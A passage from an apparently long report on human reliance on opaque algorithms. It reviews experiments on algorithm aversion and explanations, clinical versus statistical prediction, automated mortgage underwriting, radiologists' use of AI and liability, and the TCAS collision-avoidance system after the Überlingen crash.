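Staff at the fashion company Tapestry, as the first section described, followed an algorithm more readily when they could not see how it worked than when they could. If opacity is what holds people back, they should have done the reverse. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller account of the experiment. The two algorithms performed about equally well, but when staff felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted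 more recommendations from the opaque one and made better decisions with it.

The researchers then held 31 interviews with 14 employees to find out why. They call one cause "overconfident troubleshooting". Staff who could see how the interpretable algorithm worked overestimated how well they understood the complexities of demand, and they corrected recommendations that were right. With the opaque algorithm, they had no workings to troubleshoot. The other cause was that respected colleagues had helped develop the opaque algorithm, which staff who felt unsure took as a reason to accept its advice.

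So the staff had a reason to rely on the opaque algorithm, even though they couldn't follow its calculations. They might have treated an unfamiliar product from an outside supplier differently. The interviews covered only ten of the people who made these decisions, all in one company. The company can also correct a mistake like sending too many handbags to a shop.

However, Nussberger and colleagues cite an experiment in which people avoided a joke-recommending AI that they saw as opaque, even though they knew it outperformed humans. People may feel that choosing a joke for a friend, unlike stocking a shop, requires understanding the person.

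Some people would rather not have the explanation. In Chan's (2026) *Preference for Explainable AI*, online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender, with real $10,000 loans at stake. An AI had classed one unemployed borrower as low risk and another as high risk. Participants could choose whether to see its prediction, and many could also choose whether to see an explanation. About 80% asked for the prediction and only about 45% for the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

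Chan paid some participants a fixed bonus of 50 cents and others a dollar if the loan was repaid, according to Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to seek the prediction and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

In Chan's study, people with money at stake seem to have avoided the explanation because it could have made the profitable choice uncomfortable, rather than because they saw no use for it. The borrowers differed in race and gender, and participants knew that an explanation might show that the AI had counted these against someone. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), the plan registered before the study, assigned some participants to see borrowers distinguished by odd or even telephone numbers instead. When Chan removed race and gender in this way, the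 difference between the two pay schemes almost vanished.

Participants had reason to expect the explanations to cause discomfort. When explanations showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally. Other participants, who could reduce loan officers' earnings, imposed 51% higher penalties on officers who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had affected the prediction.

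Chan's participants could have had both the prediction and the explanation, so they were not giving up understanding to get accuracy. They acted on an opaque decision because not knowing the reasons suited them. An employer who rewards staff only for results could therefore lead them to rely more on opaque systems, even if the systems don't improve. However, the bonuses were tiny, and the participants were not professional lenders, who might worry about a lawsuit or be used to reading such explanations.

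People can also undervalue explanations by mistake. In a second experiment, Chan asked participants how much they would pay to learn why an AI had labelled a loan high risk. The reason might have been a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. Participants then learned that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because they could now discount the AI's warning if it was based on the gap. But the amount they offered fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when someone explained this reasoning to them.

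### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An explanation is most useful if it helps people follow the machine when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. If it only makes them follow the machine more often, it overcomes their reluctance without giving them more control.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports an experiment on loan predictions in which people who received only the AI's recommendation followed it in 62.0% of the cases where it was wrong. When people were also shown which features of the application had influenced the AI, the rate was almost the same, at 62.5%. When the explanation was a predicted outcome, the rate was 70.9%. Explanations can mislead experienced people too. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) describes a study of 228 evaluators of innovation proposals, in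 which AI systems that gave reasons could lead to worse decisions than systems that gave only a recommendation.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, show that the effect depends on the task. In their first study, 27 students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel in a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, and they could change their answer each time. After they saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence barely changed. The explanation then raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

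The students' initial confidence affected whether they switched to the AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, those least confident in their own answer switched 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those most confident.

A second study compared five groups of 20 students on ten hard puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. Students with no AI got 24.6% right. The four groups that saw the AI's answers got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Also seeing an explanation in words, a heatmap of the important parts of the image, or the AI's probability for each answer made no significant difference. A student who copied every AI answer would have scored 60%, so even the best group gained almost nothing by thinking about when to disagree.

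The results were quite different for questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which ask people to reason about short arguments. The groups again had 20 students each, and the AI answered six out of ten questions correctly.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
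| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation written by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanations helped in both ways, and only the group that saw them did better than the AI alone. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations work better for verbal problems than for visual ones. A student can compare each step of a written argument with the question on the page, but has to translate a description of a pattern back into shapes. The two tasks also used different AI models, so the type of problem may not fully explain the difference.

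Even students given the best explanations left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. Their advantage in overall accuracy is well supported, since they beat every other group by a statistically significant margin. The evidence that they caught more errors is weaker, because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for both measures, which may be a mistake. All the participants were students with a background in science or engineering, and professionals might do better in their own field.

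These results complicate the idea that people trade understanding for accuracy. The law-test students gained more understanding and more accuracy, while the puzzle students felt that they understood, but the feeling did not help them. A person who accepts a decision because the explanation sounds right may understand the machine no better than one who accepts it with no explanation.

### The overall picture

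Results differ so much between experiments that it helps to combine them in a meta-analysis, where researchers convert the results of many studies to a common scale and average them. The usual scale is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Here, a negative d means that people responded less favourably to AI than to humans.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 results from 76,142 people and finds a modest average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). If the responses follow a bell curve, about 58% of people who judge a human would be more favourable than the average person who judges an AI, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. The effect varies widely between studies. According to *Descriptive Statistics*, the full results that accompany the paper, a new study could plausibly find anything from strong aversion (−1.20) to a strong preference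 for AI (0.78).

Performance accounts for some of this variation. When experimenters described the AI as worse than the human, d was −0.53. When they described the two as equal, it was −0.23, and when they described the AI as superior, it was −0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. People therefore respond to the performance gap, as the claim requires, but on average, being told that the machine was better only brought them to about neutral. Only 35 of the 440 results come from studies in which the AI was superior, and in most of the others the experimenters gave no information about relative performance.

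The average was about the same whether people received an explanation (−0.22) or not (−0.21). This is not strong evidence that opacity matters little, because only 13 results involved explanations. People objected much less when the AI had limited autonomy (−0.05) than when it had a lot (−0.28). They may care more about keeping some control than about knowing how the machine works.

In a second meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose that people's preference for AI or humans depends on whether they think the AI is more capable and whether they think the decision needs to take account of someone as an individual. The evidence covers 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. People preferred AI only when they thought it more capable and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans, with an average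 d of −0.50.

Co-author Jackson Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that "AI appreciation occurs only when both conditions are satisfied". This limits the claim, because it implies that people could still resist a machine far better than any person wherever they want someone to consider their particular case, as they often do in medicine, hiring and the courts. But the need for personal treatment is also a perception, and people could change their minds about it. A patient might decide that a program which weighs hundreds of her test results treats her more individually than a doctor who has ten minutes for her.

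A third meta-analysis, *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), draws on 287 results from over 119,000 people. It also found that an AI's capability is one of the main influences on whether people accept it.

Aversion to AI has faded as AI has improved, mostly since 2020. In *Not all AI is created equal*, the average d was −0.33 before 2010, −0.47 from 2010 to 2014, −0.42 from 2015 to 2019, and −0.12 from 2020. People's judgements of how well AI performs changed most, and from 2020 they rated it no worse than humans. Their behaviour also changed, but it still showed some aversion, with a d of −0.19.

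This is the best evidence in these studies that reluctance fades over time, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers compared experiments on different people and tasks, so the decline may partly reflect a change in what psychologists chose to study. And the newest experiments came out in 2023, so most of the experiments provide little evidence about people who have used capable chatbots every day for years.

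A Swiss survey conducted before and after the launch of ChatGPT points the other way. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked the same questions of 1,514 people in early 2022 and another 1,488 in the summer of 2023. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" in decisions rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans alone to decide rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell significantly for four of the seven kinds of decision in the survey.

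AI improved a great deal in those 17 months, so better performance evidently doesn't automatically bring acceptance. Swiss newspapers were also writing about AI far more often, and people may have been reacting to what they read about its dangers. Two surveys aren't enough to tell whether the change was such a reaction or something lasting. But anyone who expected acceptance to grow steadily, based on the 2022 survey alone, would have been wrong.

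### What small experiments can say about large gaps

The claim is about machines that clearly outperform the best people, and few of these experiments included one. The two algorithms at Tapestry were about equally good. The speed-dating AI was better than the average participant, who had no special knowledge of dating. The widest gap was in the visual puzzles, where the AI got 60% right and unaided students got 24.6%. Students followed the AI on most puzzles but overruled it on some it got right. They might have overruled the AI less often if they had known how large the gap was, or if it had been wrong on fewer than four puzzles in ten.

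People would see fewer mistakes from a much better machine, and these experiments found that the number they see matters. Someone who uses a machine for ten cases has a 65% chance of seeing at least one error if it is right 90% of the time, but only about a 10% chance if it is right 99% of the time. So aversion that comes from watching a machine fail should be less common when failures are rare. But people who use the machine for years will eventually see it fail, and these experiments don't show whether a long run of successes would soften their reaction.

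A program can far outperform people and still make many mistakes. REDMOD, despite its lead over the radiologists, missed more than a quarter of the cancers and raised more false alarms. If Dietvorst and Bharti are right, doctors might resist such a program because it is so often visibly wrong, but readily accept one that was only slightly better than they were and almost never failed.

Outcome feedback also comes much faster in a laboratory. Participants in the speed-dating experiments learned the outcome within moments. A doctor who follows REDMOD's warning and finds nothing may have to wait a year or more to learn whether the warning was false or came before the disease could be found. Ahn and colleagues point out that such feedback is often unavailable for predictions about the distant future, such as the risk of developing a disease. Learning that a machine did well in a trial may not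 affect people the same way as watching it succeed.

Experiments like these can test preference, because researchers can change one feature of the machine and see whether people follow it more. They can hardly test pressure or dependence, because a participant who ignores the AI loses a few cents rather than a job or a customer, and an hour is too short for people to forget how to do their work. If pressure or dependence is the main reason people eventually follow opaque machines, researchers could keep finding mild aversion in the laboratory long after reliance had become normal outside it.

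Nussberger and colleagues describe a more direct test of preference, in which a hospital would offer patients a choice between two diagnostic programs. One would be vastly better than human doctors but impossible to interpret, and the other would be slightly better than doctors and interpretable. Unlike the people who moved a slider, these patients would have to live with the diagnosis.

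## Why did lenders adopt statistical judgement while clinicians resisted it?

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a simple way to predict which prisoners would succeed on parole. He took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many experts considered favourable. He tried this on 3,000 parolees from Illinois. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

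Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call this the earliest comparison they know of between a formula and an expert. Psychologists have since made well over a hundred more, and the formula has rarely been less accurate. Most clinicians have still kept using their own judgement, while lenders have handed much of theirs to computers. Both histories cover decades, long enough for money and blame to affect what each profession did.

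### Formulas against experts

A clinician usually makes a prediction by thinking over the facts of a case. Another method is to combine the facts by a fixed rule, such as a points total or a weighted equation. Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered about 20 comparisons of the two methods in a 1954 book. In every comparison, the rule did at least as well as the clinicians.

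William Grove later led a meta-analysis of 136 studies, on subjects including parole violations, medical diagnoses and business failures. The rule was clearly better in 64 of them, the clinicians were clearly better in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 64. "Clearly better" meant a difference at least as large as that between 60% and 50% accuracy. The full analysis, which Grove and four colleagues published in 2000, put the rule's average advantage at about 10%. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information used in the rule and more. Clinicians' experience made little or no difference to how well they compared with the rule.

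The rule does better partly because people don't weigh facts the same way from one case to the next. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who judged from a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He built an equation to imitate each clinician's ratings, and every equation was more accurate than the clinician it imitated. Each equation gave the test scores roughly the same weights as the clinician did, but used those weights in every case.

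However, in nearly half of the 136 studies, a clinician who ignored the rule would have lost little or no accuracy. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules for diagnosing disease were rarely superior to doctors' judgement, and that they generally involved a trade-off between missed diagnoses and false alarms. So some doctors who ignored a rule were not rejecting a clearly better method. But a rule that only equals the experts still saves money. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at the Veterans Administration, which runs hospitals for former American soldiers, cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

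### Why clinicians kept to their own judgement

Fifty-five years after Meehl's book, Vrieze and Grove's *Survey on the Use of Clinical and Mechanical Prediction Methods* (2009) asked American clinical psychologists how they made predictions. Of the 183 who replied, 98% combined information in their heads and 31% used a mechanical method. The reason non-users gave most often was that the idea was conceptually misguided. Only 37% of the psychologists surveyed replied, and if those interested in statistics were more likely to reply, the true share of users was lower.

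Opacity cannot have been the obstacle, because anyone could work through Burgess's count with a pencil and see why a prisoner had scored badly. Yet Grove and Meehl report that clinicians objected that their goal was to understand the patient, not to predict. A points total can be completely transparent and still not explain why a particular patient might attempt suicide. If professionals want that kind of understanding, an interpretable system may not satisfy them. Grove and Meehl called the objection immoral, because patients and taxpayers pay clinicians to make good decisions.

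They took more seriously the objection that a formula can leave out a decisive fact about a person. Suppose an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Nobody should trust the equation here, and clinicians argued that their patients often had "broken legs" too.

Grove and Meehl replied that a clinician who was usually right when disagreeing with the formula would do better than it overall, because the two are right equally often when they agree. Since the studies almost never show this, clinicians must overrule the formula wrongly at least as often as rightly. Grove and Meehl admitted that many disagreements come from inconsistent weighing of ordinary facts, and that these could hide a smaller number of justified exceptions. They knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement.

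They also suspected less creditable motives. Social workers might fear for their jobs if two of them with a formula could do the work of 20. Professionals also take pride in their skill, and some people resent any machine that does better than a human mind. But Grove and Meehl thought poor scientific education was probably the biggest cause. They campaigned for formulas and were not neutral about their opponents, though the 2009 survey gives them some support. How much mechanical methods were discussed in graduate school helped to explain nearly all the other relationships in the psychologists' answers.

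Employers behave in much the same way. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment*, surveyed 323 people, most of whom made or advised on hiring decisions in Europe. Many combined test scores and interview impressions mostly in their heads, usually as a team. The most common reasons they gave for not using an algorithm were that they had none available and that other stakeholders would not accept one. Some did not believe the research.

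Newer methods have not necessarily changed clinical habits either. Van Dee, Kia and Fregosi (2025) note that machine learning has shown promise in predicting how patients with schizophrenia will fare but has not yet become part of clinical practice.

Clinicians have resisted the formulas for longer than trials and training could reasonably take. Their resistance shows that people can know of a cheaper and often more accurate method for half a century without adopting it. It isn't a clean counterexample to the claim about opaque machines, because these formulas were not opaque and were often only slightly more accurate than clinicians.

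### How lenders changed over

Lenders began scoring creditworthiness numerically in the 1950s. FICO, an American scoring company, released the first universal credit score in 1989, according to CU Times' *How We Can Remove Bias From Credit Data* (2025). Scoring came to mortgages later than to other consumer credit. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, two companies that Congress created to buy home loans from lenders, introduced automated underwriting systems, or systems for judging whether an application is a good risk, in the mid-1990s.

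Freddie Mac's system, Loan Prospector, processed 40,000 loans in 1995. By 2003 it was processing 40,000 applications a day (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, *Automated Underwriting*, 2003). By 2002, lenders were making about two-thirds of all home mortgages through automated systems (Credit Slips, *Automated Underwriting*, 2006).

Before these systems, human underwriters applied fixed limits, for example on monthly payments as a share of income, and used their experience to settle borderline cases. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen point out in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* that mortgage defaults are rare, so one underwriter was unlikely to see enough of them to learn how, say, a large deposit offsets a low income. A statistical model could learn from many thousands of loans.

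Lenders and politicians were sceptical at first. They asked whether the systems would be accurate and whether poorer borrowers would suffer. Senator Carol Moseley Braun requested written assurances from both companies. Gates and Zorn, with their colleague Vanessa Perry, later tested Loan Prospector on nearly 1,000 loans from an affordable-housing programme. They compared human underwriters' judgements with those the 1995 version of the program would have given, and checked which borrowers fell 90 days behind on their payments. In the table, a rate of 1 is the average for the whole group.

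| Loan Prospector's verdict | Underwriters' verdict | Share of loans | Relative rate of serious arrears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 24.0% | 0.21 |
| Accept | Caution | 20.8% | 0.21 |
| Caution | Accept | 27.5% | 1.75 |
| Caution | Caution | 27.7% | 1.52 |

The program's assessments separated good loans from bad ones, and the underwriters' assessments added nothing to them. Averaged across the rows, the relative rate is 0.21 for loans the program accepted and 1.63 for those it marked for caution. For the underwriters, it is 1.03 for loans they accepted and 0.96 for those they doubted, so the loans they accepted did slightly worse.

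This comparison was unfair to the underwriters, because every loan in the sample had already passed a human review and the table doesn't reflect their success in turning away the worst applicants. The researchers also worked for Freddie Mac, and the loans came from a single programme with one major lender. Even so, a difference of nearly eight to one is too large for these problems alone to explain.

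Lenders could not see how Loan Prospector made its decisions. Freddie Mac published the main factors but kept the exact formula secret, and for most conventional loans the program returned only "accept" or "caution". *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) explains that lenders could sell certain loans to Freddie Mac or Fannie Mae only if those loans met the companies' secret automated rules. To find out whether a loan qualified, a lender had to run the application through the company's own system. American lenders were also legally required to tell rejected applicants why, but this did not stop them from adopting automated underwriting. In 2023, lenders still used the two companies' systems for around two-thirds of new US mortgages.

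Lenders accepted a method they were not allowed to inspect, while clinicians rejected one they could check on paper. Loan Prospector was opaque because its formula was secret. Its makers could follow it, and a lender could reasonably assume that somebody at Freddie Mac understood it. Many lenders also had people decide the difficult cases. Some ran every application through a system and had underwriters review those it did not accept.

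### Who gains, who is blamed and who decides

A lender that relies on human judgement pays for it directly. Suppose two lenders each make loans of $10,000 and lose $6,000 when a borrower defaults. One reviews applications by hand, which costs $200 per loan, and 5% of its borrowers default. The other uses a scoring system, which costs $20 per loan, and 4% default.

Manual review: $200 + (5% × $6,000) = $500 per loan

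Scoring: $20 + (4% × $6,000) = $260 per loan

The second lender saves $240, or 2.4% of the loan. It can charge up to that much less than its rival and still make as much profit. The first lender must then change its methods, lose customers or accept a smaller profit, whatever its managers think of scoring.

Only $60 of that saving comes from better predictions, and the other $180 from cheaper processing. The scoring system would save money even if it were no more accurate than the staff, and would break even with them if 8% of its borrowers defaulted. Competition can therefore make people rely on a machine that is worse at the task if it is cheap enough. Accuracy matters more on large loans. If the loan were $200,000 and the percentages stayed the same, better predictions would save $1,200, while cheaper processing would still save $180.

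Actual savings on processing were larger than in this example. Lenders told Fannie Mae that automated underwriting at the point of sale saved them about $1,300 per mortgage, according to Inman News' *Lenders reap tech paybacks* (2002). Fannie Mae was selling one of the systems, so the figure may be too high. Lenders could also make more loans. The 2002 version of Loan Prospector accepted 83% of the low- and moderate-income households that applied through it that year, while the 1995 version would have accepted about 52% of them.

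Clinics, unlike lenders, don't win business from rivals by predicting better. As with REDMOD, the benefit of a better prediction goes to the patient, so a psychologist gains little from using a formula. A bank also expects some of its loans to fail and can treat each failure as part of an average. A clinician whose patient dies may have to explain that one decision to a family or a court, and citing a low score would sound like a poor excuse.

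The third difference is who decides whether to use the statistics. Bank managers chose automated underwriting, which replaced the underwriters' judgement, whereas clinicians mostly decide for themselves whether to use a formula. Life insurance also involves a doctor's opinion about a patient, but Grove and Meehl note that the insurer follows the statistics when a strong statistical finding conflicts with the examining physician's recommendation. The insurer pays if the prediction is wrong, and the physician does not have the final say.

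Hiring fits this explanation less well. Employers gain from choosing better staff, and Neumann and colleagues say that formulas have an especially large advantage over personal judgement in hiring. Yet managers still trust their impressions. Perhaps employers can't easily see what they are losing. A bank records a default as a sum of money, but nobody records how much more a rejected candidate would have achieved. Managers may also care more about how colleagues and applicants will see their choice than about the gain. A financial gain creates pressure to use formulas only if someone can measure it and has the authority to act on it.

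A system that profits lenders may also affect people who never chose it. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that Loan Prospector's looser limits on borrowing pushed up house prices. Prices rose by an extra 1.8% over three years in areas where the market share of the system's early users was one standard deviation higher. Prices in different places also moved more closely together when their lenders used the same system, which is a mild form of the risk that Zittrain saw in connected machines.

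### A trading program its makers could not explain

Opacity was the obstacle at Man Group, a London investment firm. Some staff objected when Man AHL, its computer-driven trading unit, began to develop machine-learning strategies. Anthony Ledford, who led the research, told Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds Beware* (2016) that they resisted because the technology had disappointed people for decades. They changed their minds only when the strategy made solid returns in trials. The firm eventually used it to invest hundreds of millions of dollars of clients' money.

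Bloomberg's *The Massive Hedge Fund Betting on AI* (2017) describes an earlier time when the program was doing well in simulations, but the engineers could not explain its trades. Luke Ellis, who later became chief executive, was uneasy because he knew the program would lose money at some point, and he didn't think big clients would accept being told that nobody knew why. The team held the program back for prolonged testing.

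Man released it in 2014. By 2015 it was contributing half the profits of one of the firm's biggest funds, although it controlled only a small share of the assets, according to Markets Media's *Man Group Bets on AI* (2017).

This is close to what the claim predicts. People hesitated over a system because they could not understand it, saw it perform well, and then used it without an explanation. Ellis worried about blame, and a long test record would at least have given him something to show an angry client. Competition probably helped too, since a trading firm that doesn't use a profitable method may soon find that its rivals have it.

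But this happens unusually easily in trading. A firm soon knows how much a trade made or lost, and it can start with a small share of its money and add more later. The story also comes from a firm that had an interest in telling it. Reporters are less likely to hear about an inexplicable program that a fund tested for years and then abandoned.

### How radiologists handle opaque readings

Hospitals face some of the same pressures as lenders, such as the cost of expert time, but a radiologist still has to sign the report. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a major American hospital who used AI tools to look for breast cancer and lung cancer and to estimate children's bone age. The tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first impression and came without reasons,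 which left the radiologist less certain.

Only one of the three departments regularly used the AI's results in its final judgements. Its radiologists questioned each result by relating it to what they could see and already knew. Radiologists in the other two departments did not, and the results made no difference to their decisions. Having an AI tool is therefore poor evidence that a department relies on it. The radiologists who did rely on the AI also seem to have found a partial substitute for an explanation, rather than simply learning to do without one. Their method takes time, and it would not work for a signal like REDMOD's, which nobody can see on the scan.

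More recent evidence from Britain's National Health Service suggests that familiarity can make doctors more willing to overrule a machine. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* followed the introduction of a program that prioritises chest X-rays. Beforehand, radiologists named liability as their main ethical and legal concern. Some were wary of disagreeing with the program at first but soon became comfortable overriding it. They pointed out that the program analysed a single X-ray, while they had the patient's history and earlier images.

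That is the broken-leg argument again. It may well be right here, because the radiologists had information that the program lacked. But psychologists used to make the same argument, and the formula still outperformed them. Only a count of the overrides that proved correct could settle the question. The patients in the study expected people to become less tolerant of the software's errors as it stayed in use.

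Patients may be more willing to let the machine decide than this caution suggests. In *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, only 15% of men having a prostate scan favoured a diagnosis by AI alone when the AI was highly certain, but 52% were open to it when the question specified that the AI was more accurate than a radiologist. Greater accuracy was evidently much more persuasive than certainty, though nearly half the men did not accept AI alone even when it was more accurate.

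### The legal risk of overruling a machine

Malpractice law could push doctors to adopt statistical judgement, as competition pushed lenders. Doctors are negligent if they fall below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent colleague would have done. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, argue that once machines are demonstrably better at diagnosis, existing law will require doctors to use them. Doctors who relied on their own opinion instead would then risk liability as well as misdiagnosis.

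Froomkin and colleagues feared that the law would lead hospitals to rely too heavily on machines and eventually leave diagnosis entirely to them. They proposed changing the standard of care so that doctors keep a meaningful part in the decision. Berz disputes their starting point, arguing in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that better statistics do not by themselves create a duty to rely on AI. In her view, the duty arises only if the hospital or another institution has endorsed the system and the doctor has enough information about it to make an informed judgement. If courts agreed with Berz, an opaque system could outperform doctors for years without the law obliging anyone to follow it.

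Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of how ordinary people would assign blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people read about radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. One group read nothing about AI, and the others learned, for example, that an AI had also missed the problem or had found it.

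2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that participants were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had found what the radiologist missed. If the AI had missed it too, they judged the radiologist about as they would have with no AI. A radiologist who cared only about lawsuits would therefore prefer to work without the AI, since it could hurt their defence but wouldn't help it. Once the hospital has installed it, though, the same radiologist would be wise to follow its warnings. Fear of liability could thus slow the adoption of these systems but increase deference to them once they are in use.

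The blame also depends on how the radiologist worked. In a 2026 experiment reported in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, nearly 300 mock jurors considered another missed brain bleed, which the AI had flagged. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's warning, 75% of jurors held the radiologist at fault. When the radiologist had read the scan alone first and then again after the warning, 53% did, although the patient's injury was the same. Reading every scan twice would protect radiologists, but it would also take up some of the time that the AI is supposed to save. Nobody knows whether a second reading would help if the AI had also missed the problem (AJMC, 2026).

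Jurors in the larger study were also more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. That could help a doctor who ignored a correct warning from REDMOD. If one patient in a hundred has a hidden cancer, about 96% of the program's warnings would be false alarms, based on the figures from its test. The doctor could tell the jury this, but would lose that defence if the machine were more accurate.

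Outside the United States, juries often play no part in malpractice cases, and some legal systems rely on court-appointed experts to assess the doctor's conduct. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a randomized trial across countries. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, they conclude that following AI advice can reduce a doctor's liability.

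All of these cases were imaginary, and people who read a short description may judge differently from a jury that has heard days of evidence. The two radiology experiments also covered only missed disease, not cases in which a doctor follows a false alarm and orders a biopsy that injures a healthy patient.

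## How did pilots, weather forecasters and Go players come to rely on opaque systems?

Airline pilots, hurricane forecasters and professional Go players all act on the output of machines whose workings they cannot understand. Regulators ordered the pilots to obey the machine's instructions. The forecasters added a new model to the ones they already used and saw it do better. The Go players lost to a program and then began to study with similar ones.

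### An instruction in the cockpit

Air traffic controllers keep airliners apart by giving them different heights and routes. If that fails, the last safeguard is an on-board computer called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The United States required such a system on large aircraft after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986.

TCAS exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates when each will be closest. Above 20,000 feet, it warns of traffic 48 seconds before that moment and gives an instruction, such as "climb" or "descend", at 35 seconds. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives these figures. The pilot should respond to the instruction, called a resolution advisory, within five seconds.

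*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how the computer picks an advisory. It first projects both flight paths forward, assuming neither aircraft changes speed or direction. If they would pass too close, it works out where its own aircraft would end up after a standard climb and after a standard descent, and picks whichever leaves more vertical space. It then chooses the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction with enough room. In one example the aircraft need 400 feet between them. Stopping the climb would not achieve this, but descending at 1,500 feet a minute would, so TCAS advises that rate rather than 2,500. If both aircraft have the system, one computer chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb", so that the aircraft move in opposite directions.

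Anyone could follow these steps on paper, though not in a cockpit with 35 seconds left. The real program also has many special rules for poor data, unusual encounters and changes of advisory. *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014) quotes Michael Castle, a systems engineer working for the FAA, as saying that only "a small set of people" really understood the code. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reports that no record remained of why some of the rules were there. Airline passengers depended every day on a program with the kind of opacity Weizenbaum described in 1976.

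Flying with TCAS carries a much lower risk of collision than flying without it, although this doesn't show how TCAS compares with the best pilot. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which the system cut the risk about eightfold when one aircraft had it, and about 62-fold when both had it and both crews responded. The rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners fell nearly a hundredfold between 1970 and 2025, to about one in 650 million flight hours, partly because of better radar and air traffic control.

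### Why pilots must obey it

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo plane were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling the whole airspace from two workstations while technicians carried out maintenance. The collision warning on his screen and his telephone lines to neighbouring control centres were off.

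The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending, while the DHL crew obeyed TCAS and descended too. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the advisories began, killing all 71 people on board.

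BFU, the German accident investigator, reported that simulations showed the first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. Each crew followed its own training. The Russian crew's flight manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one, while the DHL manual gave priority to TCAS.

The accident shows why pilots cannot each decide whether to obey TCAS. The system coordinates its advisories to the two aircraft, so a crew that does the opposite of its advisory may fly into the space the other crew is using to escape. TCAS also has newer information than the controller. Zurich's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, whereas TCAS can check a threatening aircraft every second. FlightGlobal describes safety guidance for pilots that gives this difference as the reason to trust TCAS first.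 Under the same guidance, pilots should follow an advisory even when they think they can see the other aircraft, because they may be looking at the wrong one.

In 1997, before the crash, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sent governments training guidance saying that pilots should follow the advisory if it conflicted with the controller's instruction. But BFU found that the regulations and manuals in use were incomplete and partly contradictory. ICAO's amended procedures took effect in 2003, and the airline association IATA now says in its guidance that pilots "shall follow" the advisory even if it conflicts with air traffic control instructions. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot resumes following the controller's instructions.

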